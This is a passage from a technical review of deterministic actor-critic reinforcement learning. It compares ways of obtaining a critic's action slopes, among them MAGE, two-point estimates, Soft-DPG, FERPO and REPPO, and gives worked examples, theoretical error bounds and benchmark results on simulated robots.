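The learned model adds its own bias. If it estimates the effect of torque on speed as 0.25 instead of 0.2, the target slope in the example rises from 0.59 to 0.84. If it estimates 0.05, the target becomes −0.15 and the critic learns a slope with the wrong sign. The model has the same problem as the critic, because it trains on next states, not on their derivatives, and accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate derivatives. MAGE works when the derivative of a single physical step is easier to learn than the derivative of the entire future reward. This is reasonable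 to expect for smooth dynamics, but less so with stiff contacts.

### When the slope itself is random

In a noisy environment, the same torque in the same state can lead to different next states, each with a different slope. Debes and Tuytelaars argue that a critic trained towards a single slope therefore learns from a very noisy target. Their critic takes random noise as an extra input and outputs a sample of the return. The derivative of that sample with respect to the action is a sample of the slope. A second generative network produces random next states and rewards that the program can differentiate through. Training compares a set of predicted returns and slopes with a set of targets, using a statistical distance between samples.

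Repeated slope updates provably converge if $\gamma\kappa < 1$, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the next state responds to the action and the policy responds to the state. This requires $\kappa$ to be below about 1.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$, and below about 1.05 when $\gamma = 0.95$. Each slope target contains the next state's slope multiplied by the Jacobians of one step, so an error in one slope can grow as TD learning carries it backwards, as in the long chains of derivatives. TD learning for values avoids this problem because each step shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so slope training may still work when it fails.

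The experiments covered six simulated bodies, with ten runs per method. Without added noise, the new method only matched the other methods, including MAGE and a TD3 critic trained on values alone, which makes MAGE's original advantage look less general. When the agent's observations were multiplied by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, redrawn at the start of each episode, the new method beat all the others on three of the six bodies, most clearly the ant and the humanoid, while MAGE's performance dropped severely on the walker and the humanoid. With Gaussian noise in the physics, the new method again did best on three of six. It needs a lot of computation because each update draws ten samples per transition and differentiates them.

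### How much data a slope needs

A critic can also learn slopes from values alone, without a dynamics model, if the true Q-function is smooth enough. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Actor-Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling*, proved separate bounds on the two errors. For $n$ transitions, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

$$\text{squared value error} \lesssim n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}}, \qquad \text{squared slope error} \lesssim n^{-\frac{2(\beta-1)}{2\beta+d}}$$

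where $d$ is the number of state and action dimensions together and $\beta > 2$ is the smoothness of the Q-function, roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. Both rates match the classical best possible ones for functions of this smoothness.

With $\beta = 3$ and $d = 4$, the exponents are −0.6 for the squared value error and −0.4 for the squared slope error. Reducing the value error tenfold therefore takes about 46 times as much data, and reducing the slope error tenfold takes about 316 times as much. With 23 dimensions, as on the half-cheetah, the factors are about 68,000 and 18 million. Real critics do better because real tasks have more structure than the worst smooth function, but slopes are still harder to learn than values.

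A calculation explains the gap. Suppose we estimate a slope by comparing the values of two actions a distance $h$ apart, where the values have errors of size $\varepsilon$. The value errors contribute about $\varepsilon/h$ to the slope error, and for $\beta = 3$ the curvature of the function contributes about $h^2$. The total is smallest when $h$ is about $\varepsilon^{1/3}$, which leaves a slope error of about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, a value error of 0.001 allows a slope error of 0.01.

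The theorem's conditions are demanding. The Q-function must be smooth for every policy, which rules out jumps caused by contacts. The data must come from runs that restart at uniformly random states and actions. The critic also needs a penalty on its high-order derivatives with respect to the action (the third derivative when $\beta = 3$) so that it can't fit the values with a ripple. This penalty needs no extra data, and practitioners could adopt it more easily than the other conditions. But the bound averages the slope error over all states and actions, while a deterministic actor uses the slope at one action per state.

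Huang and colleagues pair this critic with an actor that climbs the critic's slope while adding noise, so it can represent several good actions. For Q-functions with several peaks, their guarantee on the final return uses only the bound on the value error. A policy that spreads its actions widely enough depends less on the slope at any one action.

### Estimating the slope from two values

Saglam and Kalogerias stopped differentiating the critic and compared its values at two nearby actions:

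$$\hat g_a = \frac{Q_w(s,\,a+\sigma u) - Q_w(s,a)}{\sigma}\;u$$

where $u$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is the smoothing width. Multiplying the result by the actor's Jacobian gives the update. In the quadratic example at a torque of 0 with $\sigma = 0.1$, a draw of $u = 1$ gives $(-0.81+1)/0.1 = 1.9$ and $u = -1$ gives 2.1. A draw of $u = 2$ gives 7.2, however, and $u = 0.5$ gives 0.49. The variance is 8.15, because this is the score-function estimate with an exact baseline under another name, computed from the critic instead of from returns.

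On average, the formula gives the slope of the critic blurred with Gaussian noise. The blur adds a bias that grows with $\sigma$ when the true function is lopsided. Suppose the value rises by 1 per newton-metre up to the best torque and falls by 3 per newton-metre beyond it. The blurred peak is then $0.67\sigma$ below the best torque, or 0.067 when $\sigma = 0.1$. A narrower blur reduces this bias but magnifies the critic's value errors, which are divided by $\sigma$ in the bound described earlier. Saglam and Kalogerias tried widths from 0.025 to 0.125. Results were similar at 0.1 and 0.125 and got worse as the width shrank, which suggests that value errors were a larger problem than the blur's bias.

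They put the formula into TD3, kept everything else the same, and averaged ten runs per task. The table shows final returns with 95% confidence intervals:

| Task | TD3 | SAC | Two-point version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,225 ± 835 | 3,946 ± 673 | 5,285 ± 413 |
| Half-cheetah | 6,745 ± 672 | 6,074 ± 406 | 7,957 ± 1,178 |
| Hopper | 3,620 ± 137 | 3,585 ± 187 | 3,688 ± 118 |
| Humanoid | 5,290 ± 149 | 5,568 ± 141 | 5,348 ± 109 |
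| Swimmer | 60 ± 9 | 58 ± 11 | 123 ± 59 |
| Walker | 4,842 ± 724 | 4,725 ± 493 | 4,954 ± 298 |

In their significance tests, the two-point version beat the baselines on three tasks and did not differ significantly from them on the rest. It learned more slowly than TD3 on the humanoid. They attribute this to the size of the networks, though the variance of the two-point estimate also grows with the number of joints.

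The new update both smooths the critic and avoids differentiating it. An actor could get the same smoothing by averaging the critic's slope over noisy actions, with much less variance than the new update unless the critic is rough. The experiment didn't include a version of TD3 that averages slopes over the same noise, so its results can't separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of avoiding the derivative.

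Keynan and colleagues found that a standard TD3 critic was nearly linear over noise three times as wide as this. Blurring such a critic would barely change its slope, so it isn't clear why the returns on the ant and the half-cheetah rose.

### Smoothing the value that the critic learns

Na and Lee put the noise into the critic's target as well. Their method, Soft-DPG, defines a new Q-function for an agent that adds Gaussian noise to every future action:

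$$Q_\sigma(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',u}\big[Q_\sigma(s',\,\pi(s')+\sigma u)\big]$$

TD3 smooths its targets in almost the same way, but as a practical trick. In Soft-DPG the smoothing follows from the definition, so the critic and the actor refer to the same noisy policy. The actor's update multiplies $Q_\sigma(s,\pi(s)+\sigma u)$ by $u/\sigma$ and needs no derivative of the critic, so it is well defined for rewards with jumps, where the true slope is zero or doesn't exist.

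The gap between $Q_\sigma$ and the ordinary Q-function is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,L_Q\,\sigma\sqrt{m}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $m$ is the number of action dimensions and $L_Q$ limits how steeply the value can change with the action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_Q = 1$, $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound is 9.9, so it shows that the bias shrinks with $\sigma$ but not that it is small. The proof also assumes that the reward changes smoothly with the action, and the method's main purpose is to handle rewards that don't.

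Na and Lee compared the deep version, Soft DDPG, with ordinary DDPG over five runs per task. They replaced the usual rewards with ones that take only discrete levels:

| Task with discretised rewards | DDPG | Soft DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 191 ± 60 | 272 ± 6 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,599 ± 350 | 1,698 ± 224 |
| Hopper | 15 ± 4 | 22 ± 9 |
| Walker | 13 ± 4 | 80 ± 47 |
| Humanoid | 580 ± 321 | 144 ± 15 |
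| Inverted pendulum | 10,275 ± 54 | 10,383 ± 3 |
| Double pendulum | 14,679 ± 4,693 | 19,284 ± 58 |

Soft DDPG had the higher average on six of the seven tasks, though on the half-cheetah and the hopper the difference was small compared with the spread between runs. With the usual rewards, DDPG did better on most tasks. It scored 2,496 to Soft DDPG's 438 on the humanoid, but Soft DDPG scored 3,742 to DDPG's 1,704 on the ant.

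The humanoid results are consistent with a variance problem. The published actor update subtracts no baseline, so a constant value of 100 multiplies the noise in every sample and, at $\sigma = 0.1$, adds a million to the variance. Averaging over several noisy actions helps, but subtracting the value at the mean action, as Saglam and Kalogerias do, would remove the problem with little extra computation. The experiments also omit TD3 and SAC, which already smooth their targets or policies, so they don't show that Soft-DPG improves on what practitioners use.

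### FERPO: fitting the actor to the best samples

REPPO trains its critic to predict values but updates its actor using the critic's slopes. Sanokowski and colleagues object to this mismatch and add that, when an agent learns only from its own fresh data, a biased update also distorts the data it collects next. Their algorithm, FERPO, trains its critic as REPPO does but changes the actor.

In each stored state, FERPO draws $K$ actions from the policy that gathered the batch and scores them with the critic. It gives each action a weight

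$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_w(s,a_i) - \tau\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i|s)}{\tau+\lambda}\right)$$

with the weights in each state adding up to 1, and then adjusts the actor to make the heavily weighted actions more probable. The entropy weight $\tau$ favours actions that the old policy rarely takes. A larger $\lambda$ evens out the weights and keeps the new policy close to the old one.

Suppose the policy has a mean of 0 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the critic is the true quadratic, and the four sampled torques are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. With $\tau = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, the weights are 0.07, 0.14, 0.28 and 0.51, and the fitted mean moves to 0.07. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best torque, 0.15, gets a weight of 0.62 and the mean moves to 0.10. FERPO tunes $\lambda$ automatically using the *effective sample size*, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, and raises $\lambda$ if a few actions have most of the weight.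 The effective sample size is 2.8 out of 4 in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

This resembles the advantage-weighted regression used in offline learning, except that the actions are new samples and the weights are normalised within each state. In both methods, a single fit can't move the mean beyond the sampled actions.

FERPO depends on the critic's slope more than is apparent from its formula. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, Sanokowski and colleagues show that the first steps of REPPO and FERPO updates both follow an average of the critic's slope, taken over the current policy's actions in REPPO and over the reweighted actions in FERPO. A slope that is wrong over a broad range of actions therefore moves both in the wrong direction. In the quadratic example with the false peak at 0.4, FERPO would also move the policy to about 0.4.

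The reweighting can help when a better peak lies further away. In one test, the exact critic had a lower peak near −1 and a higher one near 1. The policy had a mean of −0.6 with $\sigma = 0.4$. REPPO's update moved left, toward the nearer peak, while FERPO's exact update moved right. When FERPO's update was estimated from 1,024 actions sampled from the policy, it moved right in only 26% of batches, because so few actions landed near the higher peak. Sampling from a distribution twice as wide raised this to 99%. The training runs typically used only 16 samples per state, so this advantage may seldom appear in practice.

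### FERPO against REPPO

The final scores were close, as noted earlier. With approximate 95% intervals, they were:

| Tasks | FERPO | REPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 22 control tasks (return) | 897.7 ± 6.7 | 891.0 ± 6.4 |
| 8 manipulation tasks (success) | 95.7% ± 1.8 | 95.5% ± 1.9 |
| 4 humanoid walking tasks (return) | 33.2 ± 0.3 | 34.6 ± 0.2 |

On the control and manipulation tasks, FERPO reached high scores with less experience than REPPO. Their scores at the end of training differed clearly only on the walking tasks, where REPPO did better. Its lead comes from the G1 robot, as the two algorithms did about equally well on the other robot, the T1.

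FERPO evaluates the critic at 16 actions, while REPPO differentiates it at one. FERPO's updates still took 6.9% less time than REPPO's, and 22.2% less when FERPO stored the critic's scores and reused them. It used over a fifth more graphics memory. At 32 or more samples per state, FERPO was slower than REPPO unless it stored the scores.

A test by Sanokowski and colleagues bears more directly on the argument against slopes. On a G1 walking task, they cut the critic's width from 124 units to 62, and FERPO's return fell from 23.0 to 6.3 while REPPO's fell from 22.1 to 4.2. If the smaller critic had done harm mainly through errors in its slopes, FERPO's return should have fallen much less than REPPO's. It fell only slightly less, so errors in the critic's values probably caused most of the drop. The test used only two runs per setting, and the researchers didn't measure the slope errors.

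### Choosing between them

No published experiment in this group compares slope training to a value-only actor on the same tasks. The choice between them depends on what is wrong with the critic.

A value-only update smooths out ripples and jumps narrower than the policy's noise, but it reproduces a broad error, such as a peak in the wrong place. Slope training can help with broad errors because the dynamics model predicts what a different action would have done, information that is missing from a buffer with one action per state. Slope training can't help if the model is wrong in the same places as the critic, or if the values at the next state are wrong, since the slope target also depends on those values.

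An agent with a simulator can test other actions from the same state without a learned model. Sanokowski and colleagues tried this in a variant of FERPO whose critic predicts only the value $V$ of a state. The simulator runs one step for each of 16 sampled actions, and each action's score is the resulting reward plus $\gamma V(s')$. The critic no longer has to learn how the reward depends on the action, which is hard when rewards are rare. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum with sparse rewards, this variant scored 325 on average over 12 runs, compared with 99 for the standard version. It needed 17 times as many simulated steps, but the simulator ran them in parallel, so each training round took only 8% longer. A real robot can't try 16 actions from the same state, so a learned model would have to predict their results, and its errors would affect the scores.
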